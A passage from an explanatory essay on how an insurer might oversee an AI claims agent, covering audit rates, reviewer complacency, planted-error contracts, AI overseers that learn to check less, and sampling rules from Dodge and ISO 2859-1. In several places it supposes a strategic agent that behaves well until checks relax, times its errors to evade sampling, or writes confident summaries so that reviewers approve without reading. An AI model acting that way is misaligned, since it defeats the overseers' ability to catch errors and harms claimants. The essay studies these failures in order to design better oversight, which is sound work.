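| Claims per week | 100 | 900 |
| Errors by the agent | 10 | 4.5 |
| Share reviewed | 100% | 0% |
| Escaped errors | 1 | 4.5 |
| Escaped errors per 100 claims | 1 | 0.5 |

The reviewed claims end up with twice the rate of escaped errors of the unreviewed windscreen claims, even though the reviews prevented nine errors. A manager who compared only the last row might conclude that reviewing claims makes them worse. Comparing companies by how many investor visits they receive has the same problem, because Fu found that investors visit weak companies more often.

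Advice can also make checking look better than it is. Suppose a specialist who reviews one kind of claim also rewrites the agent's instructions, and the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 2%. The specialist catches 90% of the remaining errors, so 0.2% of claims end up wrong. The new instructions account for 3 percentage points of the 4.8-point improvement, and the reviews account for 1.8. If the insurer credited the reviews with the whole improvement, it would keep paying for them, even though each review costs $10 and saves only $9 at an error rate of 2%.

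It is hard to learn from VC firms how expertise affects monitoring, because promising companies and expert investors tend to end up together. Bernstein and colleagues note that companies with more experienced investors do better, but those investors may choose better companies as well as monitor them better. Founders also choose their investors. Fu cites Hsu (2004), which found that startups with several offers prefer investors with strong reputations, even at a lower valuation. Companies with expert investors might therefore have done well whoever monitored them.

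### An argument for intervening less

Many VC firms now advertise themselves as "founder-friendly" and exercise little oversight. *Excessive Risk-Taking and Founder Friendly VCs* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2023) presents a model in which intervening less can benefit the investor as well as the founder, whereas the usual explanation is that firms are competing for deals at their own expense.

In the model, a founder knows whether a risky project will succeed and recommends either that project or a safe one. The investor decides which to fund, later receives some information about its progress, and may then fire her. Because the risky project has a larger potential payoff, the investor is more reluctant to fire her if he believes it will succeed. A strategic founder, who wants to stay in charge, therefore has a reason to recommend the risky project even when she knows it will fail.

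Suppose, to simplify, that the investor fires 40% of founders who run safe projects and 20% of those who run risky ones. A founder who recommends the risky project raises her chance of staying from 60% to 80%. If the investor instead fired 15% in either case, she would gain nothing by lying. Banerjee and Szydlowski show that an investor who can commit in advance would choose to intervene equally often in both kinds of project, and less often overall. The founder then tells the truth, and both are better off. A reputation for being founder-friendly can serve as such a commitment, and so can a portfolio too large for the investor to watch every company closely.

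The earlier argument for an audit floor also relied on commitment, but there the insurer had to promise not to check too little. The two arguments are compatible, since in both the overseer does worse by reacting freely to its current beliefs about the agent. Auditing a claim also differs from firing a founder, because an audit can collect information without immediately affecting the agent.

The insurer could run into the founder's problem if its reviewers overturn refusals more readily than payments, perhaps because refused claimants complain. If the vendor then trains the agent to avoid reversals, the agent will learn to pay doubtful claims. To prevent this, the reviewers would have to check both kinds of decision at the same rate and apply the same standard of evidence to both.

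In the model, when the founder's information is more accurate, she lies more often and the investor intervenes less, because the founder's recommendation is more likely to be right. Leaving the decision to intervene to an outside director who knows less can make the founder honest again, since the director's decision depends less on what she said. This is a reason for the insurer to have some claims decided by a reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's recommendation. It doesn't justify choosing an ignorant reviewer, who would miss ordinary mistakes. Banerjee and Szydlowski warn against reading their model as a general case against monitoring.

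### Taking investment advice from a machine

Research on automated investment advice is closer to AI oversight, but much of it measures how much people rely on a system rather than how closely they check it. *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2019) had 550 members of the Swedish public make 25 investment choices. Participants could then keep their own choices or replace them with those of an algorithm or a finance professional. They were most willing to delegate to the algorithm and least willing to delegate to a professional paid a fixed fee.

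People who trusted the algorithm or professional more were more likely to delegate, as were people who tended to shift blame onto others. Those who had made better choices themselves were less likely to delegate. The insurer's specialists might likewise be more reluctant than its generalists to let an agent decide claims. But participants either handed over their choices or kept them, so the experiment can't show how closely an expert would supervise an agent after delegating.

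D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) come closer to measuring monitoring in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*. They found that investors logged in to their accounts more often after they adopted an automated tool for improving their portfolios. This is evidence that automation doesn't always make people pay less attention. However, logging in doesn't show that an investor examined the advice, and people may just be curious about a new tool.

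In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested how customers respond when a person supervises an AI system. At a large German savings bank, 27 bankers assessed personal loans as possible investments, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's estimate of the risk. The researchers then gave customers advice on ten of these loans. They told some customers that the advice came from an AI system, others that it came from a banker, and the rest that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI system. The analysis covered 130 customers, who had €100 to invest or keep for each loan.

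Customers followed advice from a banker working with AI 15.5 percentage points more often than advice from AI alone. On the four loans where both gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with the banker and 68% without. The banker's involvement had not made the advice noticeably better, since both versions were right about seven of the ten loans. In an online follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues found that people followed the joint advice more because they felt more comfortable trusting a person. They found no evidence that people expected it to be more accurate.

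In this case the extra reliance helped customers, and those advised by a banker with AI ended up with about 45% more money. Yang and colleagues caution that such reliance could harm customers if the AI system's predictions were unreliable. The experiment doesn't show how well customers spotted the three wrong recommendations.

The same effect could weaken the insurer's other safeguards. Suppose claimants successfully challenge 30% of wrongful refusals when they know that an AI agent made the decision, but only 20% when the letter says that a member of staff reviewed it. If an overloaded reviewer catches only 10% of wrongful refusals, the reviewer and the claimants together correct 28%, slightly fewer than the claimants would have corrected without the reviewer. These figures are invented, but the insurer could find the real ones by comparing how often claimants appeal after each kind of letter.

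### Supervising doctors and inspecting factories

Researchers in two other fields have assigned extra oversight at random, so that their results aren't skewed by overseers going where they expect trouble. Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) did this with residents, the junior doctors in American hospitals, in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education*. A senior doctor either joined the residents on their rounds of patients already in the hospital (closer supervision) or was available but did not join them (standard supervision). Closer supervision did not significantly reduce medical errors, and residents felt less autonomous.

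The trial took place in a single hospital and may have missed a modest benefit. It added supervision to a system that already had plenty, so it provides no evidence that hospitals could safely leave residents unsupervised. There may have been few errors left to catch, as when a generalist rechecks a specialist's claims. The residents' loss of autonomy matters because they are learning to work independently. The insurer has less to lose from supervising an AI agent too closely, because an agent with fixed weights isn't learning.

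*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) studied pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator had limited resources and normally let its officials decide which factories to visit. The researchers had a random group of factories inspected much more often, but this did little to reduce pollution. Inspectors were much better at finding the worst polluters when they chose the factories themselves, and the regulator rarely imposed heavy penalties on other factories. Most of the extra inspections therefore went to factories that were unlikely to face heavy penalties.

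For the insurer, 100 checks of randomly chosen claims would find about 1.3 errors, while 100 checks of injury claims would find nine. Specialists who know which files to suspect might find even more. Expertise therefore helps overseers choose what to check, as well as catch more of the errors in what they check. But knowing which files to suspect takes experience with the particular agent, and no one has that in the first weeks after a new version arrives.

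The insurer still needs some random audits to estimate the overall error rate and find errors in files that nobody suspected. It could reasonably set aside enough random checks to meet the audit floor and let specialists choose the rest. The random checks won't deter anyone unless the insurer acts on the results.

### What carries over to AI agents

The most consistent result from venture capital research is that convenience affects how much investors monitor. Lerner found that distance affects who sits on a company's board, Fu found that investors visit nearby companies more often, and Bernstein and colleagues found that better flights improved results. For claims reviewers, the inconvenience may be having to open four different systems to see what the agent did. If better software reduced the cost of a specialist's check from $10 to $7, the error rate at which a check pays for itself would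 fall from 2.2% to about 1.6%. More checks would then be worthwhile, even though the agent was no less reliable.

Overseeing an AI agent almost certainly won't produce benefits as large as those in venture capital. An investor can lose no more than the money it put in but may earn many times that amount, so one piece of good advice can pay for years of visits. The insurer gains nothing extra when the agent decides a claim unusually well. Founders can also apply an investor's advice to later decisions, which an agent with fixed weights can't do on its own.

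However, the insurer can run cleaner experiments than any investor because it can run two copies of its agent. A VC firm can't put the same founder in charge of two identical companies and visit only one. The insurer could divide incoming claims between the copies at random, audit 5% of one copy's decisions and 20% of the other's, and tell each copy its audit rate. Specialists would later check random samples of the same size from each copy's decisions to see whether the copy with fewer audits made more errors.

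Suppose the true error rates were 5% and 3%. With specialists who catch 90% of errors, the insurer would need to check about 1,700 claims from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would cost about $34,000. But if nobody catches the extra errors, a difference of two percentage points across 1,000 claims a week costs the insurer $10,000 a week, so the experiment could pay for itself within a month.

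## What happens to oversight as people get used to an AI system

An audit rate determines how many claims a specialist reviews, but not how closely. After months of opening files that turn out to be correct, the specialist may get better at spotting incorrect ones, or may stop looking for them. Either way, the catch rate the insurer measured in the first month will no longer be accurate.

People worried about this long before AI agents existed. Mitchell and colleagues trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Later researchers described *automation complacency*, the tendency to watch a system less closely because it usually works.

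Mitchell and colleagues expect AI agents to have the same effect. They doubt that people will adapt to agents the way they adapted to search engines, because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Mitchell and colleagues rely on earlier studies, some about chatbots and essay writing, so their paper can't show how quickly people reviewing an agent's actions lose attention.

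### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could switch on full auto-approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next.)

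Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. Newcomers approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default setting pushes newcomers towards approving every action.

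The heaviest users may also have been different from the start. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. If cautious people use the agent less, the auto-approval rate will rise with experience even if nobody changes their habits.

The rise in interruptions also doesn't prove that people step in more often overall. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They may even intervene less, because newcomers can also step in by refusing an action when the agent asks for permission. If, for example, a newcomer refuses 3% of requests and a turn contains ten of them, the chance of at least one refusal is 26%, far above the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupt.

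Data from Anthropic's other customers are more concerning. People had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where errors are presumably more common. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which may well be true. But people are still supervising least closely the tasks that they should probably check most under the threshold rule.

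### Better-aimed supervision or fading attention

An increase in interruptions is compatible with both better and worse oversight. Suppose the claims agent gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and reviewers go from stopping 5% of its decisions to stopping 9%:

| | Decisions stopped | Wrong decisions among them | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Later, if supervision is better aimed | 90 | 40 | 80% |
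| Later, if attention has faded | 90 | 10 | 20% |

In the last row, reviewers might be stopping the agent mostly for reasons unrelated to errors. Claude Code users sometimes do this. About 17% of their interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, while in 32% they supplied missing context or a correction.

To find out which row applies, the insurer has to know which decisions were wrong, including those that nobody stopped. It could have a second specialist audit a random sample of both stopped and unstopped decisions, or plant errors and compare how many the same reviewers catch in their first month and their twelfth. It should also compare similar claims, in case experienced reviewers receive harder ones.

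Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind, although it lasted a single session. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

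The testers were working on a practice project, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and Anthropic published the results to promote the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random, so those who saw it late may have been people who clicked faster. It also doesn't report the overall rate at which the classifier blocked harmless commands. Still, a catch rate of 17% near the start is already very low, and the results are hard to explain without some loss of attention.

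In ordinary use, people's attention depends on what they are approving. Users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Most single actions are routine, while a plan gives users a real choice about how to proceed.

Together, the two Anthropic studies suggest that people quickly stop paying attention when they have to approve one action after another. It is still unknown whether experienced users who have stopped approving each action catch more errors by watching and interrupting, because nobody has planted errors in their work to test this.

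### Relaxing without new evidence

People who use agents at work describe both justified and unjustified reasons for checking less. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably.

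Reducing checks after good results is reasonable if someone has verified those results. But one interviewee had stopped caring because the requests all looked similar, which is weak evidence that the next one is safe. Another almost abandoned review when work was due in three hours. Still, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater access to the system.

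The survey collected self-reports from volunteers only once, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably higher than it suggests. They also warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Mitchell and colleagues see a similar danger in training. If the insurer's vendor retrained the claims agent on approvals from tired reviewers, the agent could learn to write confident summaries that reviewers accept without opening the file.

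People can also start checking an AI system's output less without trusting it more. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, mostly computing students, assessed an AI system's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each answer, they rated their trust in the system and chose whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject its help, use it but verify the output, or delegate the task fully.

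Participants were much more willing to delegate when they trusted an answer more than usual, but even when trust was high, they chose to verify or reject the answer in 79% of cases. With each further task, the odds that they would choose a greater degree of delegation rose by 22% after adjusting for trust, though trust itself showed no such trend. At that rate, someone with a 10% chance of delegating fully on the first task would have about a 27% chance on the seventh.

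The effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 45% per task, and the participants' choices had no consequences. Participants may have learned the task, become comfortable with the system or grown tired. Chiatti and colleagues propose that future studies record *delegation traces*, meaning what people hand over, what they check afterwards and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. They haven't yet tested the method. An insurer could collect similar data by logging which documents a specialist opens before approving a claim.

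### Why better AI makes careful checking harder to reward

Even a reviewer who never gets tired gains less from careful checking as the agent improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call the resulting problem the *human-AI contracting paradox*.

Suppose that reading a file carefully instead of just clicking "approve" costs a specialist effort worth k = $2, and that the insurer can't observe this effort. It therefore offers a bonus B for each error the specialist catches. A careful check catches an error with probability p × d, so the effort is worthwhile only when

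p × d × B ≥ k, which is the same as B ≥ k/(p × d).

The bonus has to be proportional to 1/p, so it doubles when the error rate halves. But the insurer's average cost doesn't rise, because it pays the larger bonus less often.

The cost does rise if the insurer rewards accuracy instead, paying an amount R for every claim that ends up with the right decision. A specialist who approves everything is already right on a share 1 − p of claims, and careful checking adds only p × d to that. R must therefore also be at least k/(p × d), but the insurer now pays it on almost every claim. With specialists who catch 90% of errors and 1,000 claims a week, the costs are:

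| Agent's error rate | Minimum payment (B or R) | Weekly cost of paying per caught error | Weekly cost of paying per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $44 | $2,000 | $44,000 |
| 1.5% | $148 | $2,000 | $148,000 |
| 0.1% | $2,222 | $2,000 | $2.2 million |

At an error rate of 1.5%, the insurer would pay $148,000 for accuracy in order to prevent losses of $6,750.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers and reviewers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. A more complicated rule, such as a prize for a perfect score, might slow this growth, but the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero. Paying only for answers that pass a random spot check doesn't help, because each payment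 must then be larger.

The theorem covers pay that depends only on whether final answers are right, so it doesn't rule out a bonus for each confirmed catch. But at an error rate of 0.1%, a specialist who checks 100 claims a week would earn the $2,222 bonus about once every 11 weeks, and many people would want extra pay to accept such an irregular income. Large bonuses also tempt reviewers to dispute correct decisions, and someone else then has to settle those disputes.

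The paradox matters most when errors are rare but very expensive. If an error costs $500 and the agent makes one in 1,000 decisions, a careful check saves 45 cents on average, which isn't worth $2 of effort. When oversight is worthwhile but hard to reward, an organisation may delay adopting the AI system, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine.

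Bastani and Cachon's research also suggests that organisations benefit when an AI system is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If reviewers know that the claims agent gets 10% of disputed injuries wrong, a $22 bonus is enough to make it worthwhile to check those claims carefully.

### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a contract that doesn't depend on how often the AI system makes real mistakes. The employer deliberately shows a wrong AI answer in a random share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus b whenever the reviewer corrects one. Reviewers know the share but not which tasks contain planted errors. In the insurer's case, careful checking is worthwhile when

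ρ × d × b ≥ k.

If the insurer plants errors in 5% of files, a bonus of $44 is enough, which costs an average of $2 per file. This holds whether the agent gets one real claim in 20 wrong or one in 100,000. Because specialists can't recognise a planted error without checking the file, they have a reason to check every file carefully, and should catch the agent's own errors too.

Yin and colleagues also allow reviewers to vary their effort e. If q(e) is the chance of catching an error, c(e) is the cost of the effort and μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to the reviewer, the best effort satisfies

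ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e).

The left side is the reward for a little more effort, and the right side is the burden of that effort. The AI system's error rate doesn't appear on either side, so reviewers have no reason to put in less effort as the system improves.

Using planted errors to motivate reviewers can conflict with using them to measure performance. If the insurer plants errors in 5% of files, reviewers who see all 1,000 claims will encounter about 50 planted errors and 15 real ones a week. That is too many planted errors for a realistic test of the reviewers' catch rate, but planting them in only 0.5% of files would raise the necessary bonus to $444.

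Nobody has shown that this contract works on people. Yin and colleagues used real survey and protein data in their experiments, but they assumed how annotators' effort would respond to pay. A bonus also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert but doesn't make them able to. If attention fades after 50 files because people are tired, shorter shifts may help more than a larger bonus.

### AI overseers that learn to check less

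AI overseers don't get tired, but those that remember a partner's record may still become less vigilant. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this with a game in which four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each knows one part and can pay a coin to check another. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one at random. The tested model controlled three agents, and the fourth followed a script that set when it would be wrong.

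Chen compared agents that remembered earlier games with copies of the same model that didn't:

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory and a reliable partner | With memory and a partner that failed once, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
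| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when the partner was always reliable. One failure at the start made this drop smaller in Opus and GPT-5.1 and eliminated it in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not change how often Sonnet checked. When the partner failed after several good games, Opus and Sonnet started checking more often again. Trust generally recovered more slowly after a failure than it had formed with a reliable partner.

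After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the partner that had failed, while the two Claude models rechecked the whole team. Two failures in a row had a much stronger effect than two far apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable partner after consecutive failures, compared with 24% when the same number were spread out. This could make sense when overseeing a claims agent, because a run of errors may mean that an update has gone wrong. But an overseer that responds only to clusters of failures could miss an agent whose failures are regular but spread out.

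More checking didn't lead to better results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to trust its partner, did worst in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. This result depends on the rules of the game. An insurer, for example, can usually delay a payment without such severe consequences. The samples were also small, with only five runs per model for the reliable partner, and the agents were teammates rather than appointed overseers.

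The scripted partner didn't try to exploit their trust either. A strategic claims agent could behave well until an AI reviewer had cut its checks by 85%. The insurer can prevent this by choosing the audit sample itself and giving the reviewer each claim without the agent's track record. Unlike a human specialist, an AI reviewer can start every file with no memory of the previous ones.

### Signs that oversight has become nominal

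The insurer's ordinary records can show signs that reviewers have stopped looking closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the work is more complex. Skilled reviewers can also be quick, so it makes more sense to compare a specialist with their own past reviews of similar claims than with slower colleagues. But even a skilled specialist can't have read a 20-page injury file that they approved in ten seconds.

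A high agreement rate is even harder to interpret. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its decisions wrong, and the specialists reviewing it catch 90% of those errors and never dispute a correct decision. They agree with the agent 95.5% of the time. If agreement then rises to 98.65%, the agent's error rate may have fallen to 1.5%, or it may still be 5% and the specialists' catch rate may have fallen to 27%. The insurer can't tell which happened from the agreement rate alone, and a rule that relaxed checking whenever agreement rose would make things worse if the catch rate had fallen.

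Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. If specialists request a medical report as rarely for a $50,000 injury claim as for a $500 one, they are probably not assessing the larger claim properly.

Missed planted errors are the most direct evidence, because the insurer knows there was an error to find. A group of reviewers who still catch 90% of errors would find 14 or fewer of 20 planted ones only about 1% of the time, while a group whose catch rate had fallen to 50% would do so about 98% of the time. By planting five errors a week, the insurer could detect such a decline within a month. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding with a break, a change of duties or retraining.

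They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of meeting the goal. Specialists who know that the insurer tracks reading time can leave a file open while they do something else. But they still have to check the claim to catch a well-disguised planted error.

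## Writing rules that relax and tighten oversight

An organisation that adjusts its checking by instinct will probably relax after a quiet month and overreact after an embarrassing error. Tomašev and colleagues note that people can quickly lose trust in automation when it fails unexpectedly. With a written rule, the organisation decides in advance which results lead to more checking and which lead to less. Factories have used such rules since the 1940s, and the mathematics applies to insurance claims with few changes.

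### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for inspecting goods as they come off a production line. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) reviews the plan and its many descendants. Under Dodge's plan, inspectors check every item until i items in a row are free of defects, then check only a random fraction f of the items. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking every item until another i in a row are free of defects.

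Suppose that a constant share p of items is defective, that defects are independent of one another, and that inspectors never miss one. The chance that i items in a row are all clean is Q = (1 − p)^i. Full checking then lasts for u = (1 − Q)/(p × Q) items on average, and sampling lasts for v = 1/(f × p). Inspectors check every item in the first stage and a fraction f in the second, so the average share they check is

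F = (u + f × v)/(u + v) = f/(f + (1 − f) × Q).

Errors escape only among the items that nobody checks, so the escaped-error rate is p × (1 − F).

For the claims agent, let i be 100 and f be 10%:

| Agent's error rate | Average length of full checking | Average length of sampling | Share of claims checked | Escaped errors, as a share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,360 claims | 200 claims | 95% | 0.25% |
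| 1% | 173 claims | 1,000 claims | 23% | 0.77% |
| 0.2% | 111 claims | 5,000 claims | 12% | 0.18% |

An agent that decides 5% of claims incorrectly has only a 0.6% chance of getting all of any given 100 right, so it spends more than three weeks under full checking for every day or so of relaxed checking.

More errors escape from the middling agent than from the bad one, because staff check nearly all of the bad agent's work. The escaped-error rate peaks at about 1.1%, when the agent errs on about 2.1% of claims. Quality engineers call this peak the *average outgoing quality limit*. An insurer that follows the plan can therefore cap the escaped-error rate without knowing the agent's error rate, as long as the agent's error rate stays constant and the insurer's checkers make no mistakes.

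### Checkers who miss errors

Real checkers aren't perfect, and every error they miss looks like a clean claim. With a catch rate of d, the chance of an apparently clean run rises to (1 − p × d)^i, and the escaped-error rate becomes p × (1 − d × F). If the agent's true error rate is 5%, the same plan gives:

| Checker | Chance that 100 claims in a row look clean | Share of claims checked | Escaped errors, as a share of claims |
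|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.6% | 95% | 0.25% |
| Specialist (catches 90%) | 1.0% | 92% | 0.9% |
| Generalist (catches 50%) | 8.0% | 58% | 3.5% |

About 27 more errors escape each week with generalists than with specialists. Generalists would miss about 18 of these even if they checked as many claims as specialists do. The other eight or so escape because the agent's record looks better than its actual performance, so the rule relaxes checking when it shouldn't. Although generalists cost less per check, checks and escaped errors together cost the insurer about $20,000 a week with generalists and $13,500 with specialists.

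The insurer could require a longer clean run when the checkers are weaker. If generalists need 200 clean claims in a row, they end up checking 95% of claims, about as many as a perfect checker would under the original plan. But 2.6% of claims still contain an escaped error, because a longer run doesn't help generalists catch more of the errors in the files they open. The ceiling on escaped errors also disappears. If the agent's error rate rose to 20%, generalists would check every claim and still miss half of the errors.

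An insurer with few specialists should assign them to the full checking used to decide whether to give the agent more freedom. When specialists do the full checking and generalists do the later sampling, 1.2% of claims contain an escaped error, compared with 3.2% when they swap roles. This takes a lot of the specialists' time if the agent makes many errors, but an agent that errs on 0.2% of claims would need full checking for only about 110 claims in every 10,000.

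### Error rates that change

Dodge's ceiling assumes a constant error rate, but an update could suddenly make the agent much worse. If its error rate jumps to 5% while perfect checkers are sampling 10% of claims, the agent makes an average of 200 claims by the time they catch an error, and nine other errors have gone unchecked. The checkers have a 95% chance of catching at least one error within about 600 claims.

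That average doesn't depend on the new error rate. When staff find a share f × d of errors, they find the first one after an average of 1/(f × d) errors, so 1/(f × d) − 1 escape. Those errors happen within hours if the agent becomes much worse, but take weeks if it becomes slightly worse. The sampling rate therefore limits how many errors escape before the insurer reacts, but not how long the insurer takes to react.

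Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a ceiling when the error rate varies, though a different one. With perfect checkers it is

(1/f − 1)/(1/f + i),

which is 9/110, or 8.2%, for the claims agent. The worst case is an agent that decides every claim correctly under full checking and every claim wrongly under sampling. It needs 100 correct decisions to relax the checks. It then makes ten wrong ones on average before staff catch it, and nine of those escape. According to Hryniewicz, White (1965), in *Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class of Continuous* Sampling Inspection Plans, showed that this ceiling describes a process run by an all-knowing "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector.

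An AI agent that can tell when checking has relaxed is much closer to the demon than a machine that stamps out bolts is. Critics of the ceiling call its conditions hardly realistic, which is fair for the machine but less so for the agent. The insurer should therefore pick claims at random and not tell the agent which stage it is in. Checking every tenth item is acceptable on a production line, but a strategic agent could learn the pattern. The insurer should also count how often it returns to full checking, because Dodge's plan doesn't take earlier failures into account, so the demon can requalify for relaxed checking any number of times.

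### Gentler rules

Hryniewicz considers the plan's weakest point to be the return to full checking after a single error, because frequent changes in the amount of inspection are hard to organise. An insurer whose agent gets 1% of claims wrong would have to increase its checks from 100 a week to 1,000 roughly every eight days, and few claims departments have enough spare specialists to do that.

CSP-2, a later version by Dodge and a colleague, lets sampling continue after one error and returns to full checking only if inspectors find another within a set number of checks, usually i. If an agent had an error rate of 0.2%, staff would have an 18% chance of finding a second error within 100 checks, so they could usually keep sampling. At an error rate of 5%, they would almost certainly find a second error, but about nine others would go undetected before they did.

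Another version, CSP-3, adds an immediate check of the next four items after the first error. If the agent has broken down and gets half its claims wrong, four checks have a 94% chance of revealing it. If its error rate has risen to 5%, the chance is only 19%, so the extra checks mainly help catch sudden breakdowns.

When sampling turns up a defect, inspectors can also look back at other items. In one version of the procedure in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, they check the rest of the segment from which they drew the defective item. For a claims agent, it makes more sense to look back at similar claims than at neighbouring ones. If an audit shows that the agent misread a clause about burst pipes, staff should reopen its other recent decisions under that clause.

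### The levels of ISO 2859-1

ISO 2859-1, the international standard for inspecting batches by sample, takes a more gradual approach. Its third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), covers records and administrative procedures as well as goods, so an insurer could apply it to claims decisions. The user sets an *acceptance quality limit*, the worst average error rate it will tolerate, and inspectors accept or reject each batch based on the number of errors in a sample.

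Inspection starts at the normal level. At the tightened level, it becomes harder for a batch to pass, and at the reduced level, inspectors take smaller samples. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces the standard back to the American military standard MIL-STD-105. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* lists what moves a supplier from one level to another under the last version of that standard:

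| Current level | New level | What triggers the change |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Inspectors reject 2 of 5 consecutive batches |
| Tightened | Normal | 5 consecutive batches pass |
| Tightened | Inspection stops | 5 consecutive batches remain at the tightened level |
| Normal | Reduced | 10 consecutive batches pass |
| Reduced | Normal | 1 batch fails |

The ISO standard has the same levels, but in 1999 ISO introduced its own procedure for moving from normal to reduced inspection. The third edition adds *skip-lot* inspection for producers with good quality controls. The final draft of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025) allows inspectors to check two in five batches, chosen at random, once the previous ten have met the criteria.

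Suppose the insurer treats each day's 200 claims as a batch. Staff check 20 of them and reject the day's work if they find two or more errors. (These sample sizes are invented, and the standard has its own tables.) Under the American switching rules, the chances are:

| Agent and checkers | One day's work fails | At least 2 of the first 5 days fail | The first 10 days all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
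| 5% wrong, specialists | 23% | 32% | 8% |
| 5% wrong, generalists | 9% | 6.5% | 40% |
| 1% wrong, specialists | 1.4% | 0.2% | 87% |

Occasional mistakes, which were the problem for the good agent under Dodge's plan, have little effect on it here. But a bad agent again looks good when generalists check its work. It has a 40% chance of passing ten days in a row and qualifying for reduced inspection, compared with 8% when specialists check.

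Batches have another advantage if the insurer can hold payments overnight. When a day's sample fails, staff can review all 200 claims before any money goes out. Dodge's plan doesn't allow this, because the earlier claims have already gone through by the time sampling reveals a problem.

Rules for stopping inspection are also useful. Under Dodge's plan, people could keep checking every decision by a bad agent forever. Under ISO 2859-1, if a supplier can't get off tightened inspection, sampling inspection stops until the supplier improves its process.

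### A complete regime for the claims agent

The insurer could combine these ideas in a regime with three levels for each kind of claim. Specialists do all the checking:

| Level | Share of claims checked | When to relax | When to tighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | After 100 clean checks in a row, move to one-third | If the agent hasn't qualified after 1,000 claims, decide whether to keep using it |
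| One-third | 33% | After another 100 clean checks in a row, move to the floor | After any error, return to full checking |
| Floor | 11% | Never | After an ordinary error, return to one-third; after a grave one, return to full checking |

The insurer also plants errors, and it may relax the checks only if specialists have caught at least 15 of the last 20 planted errors. A team that catches only half of errors would rarely catch that many.

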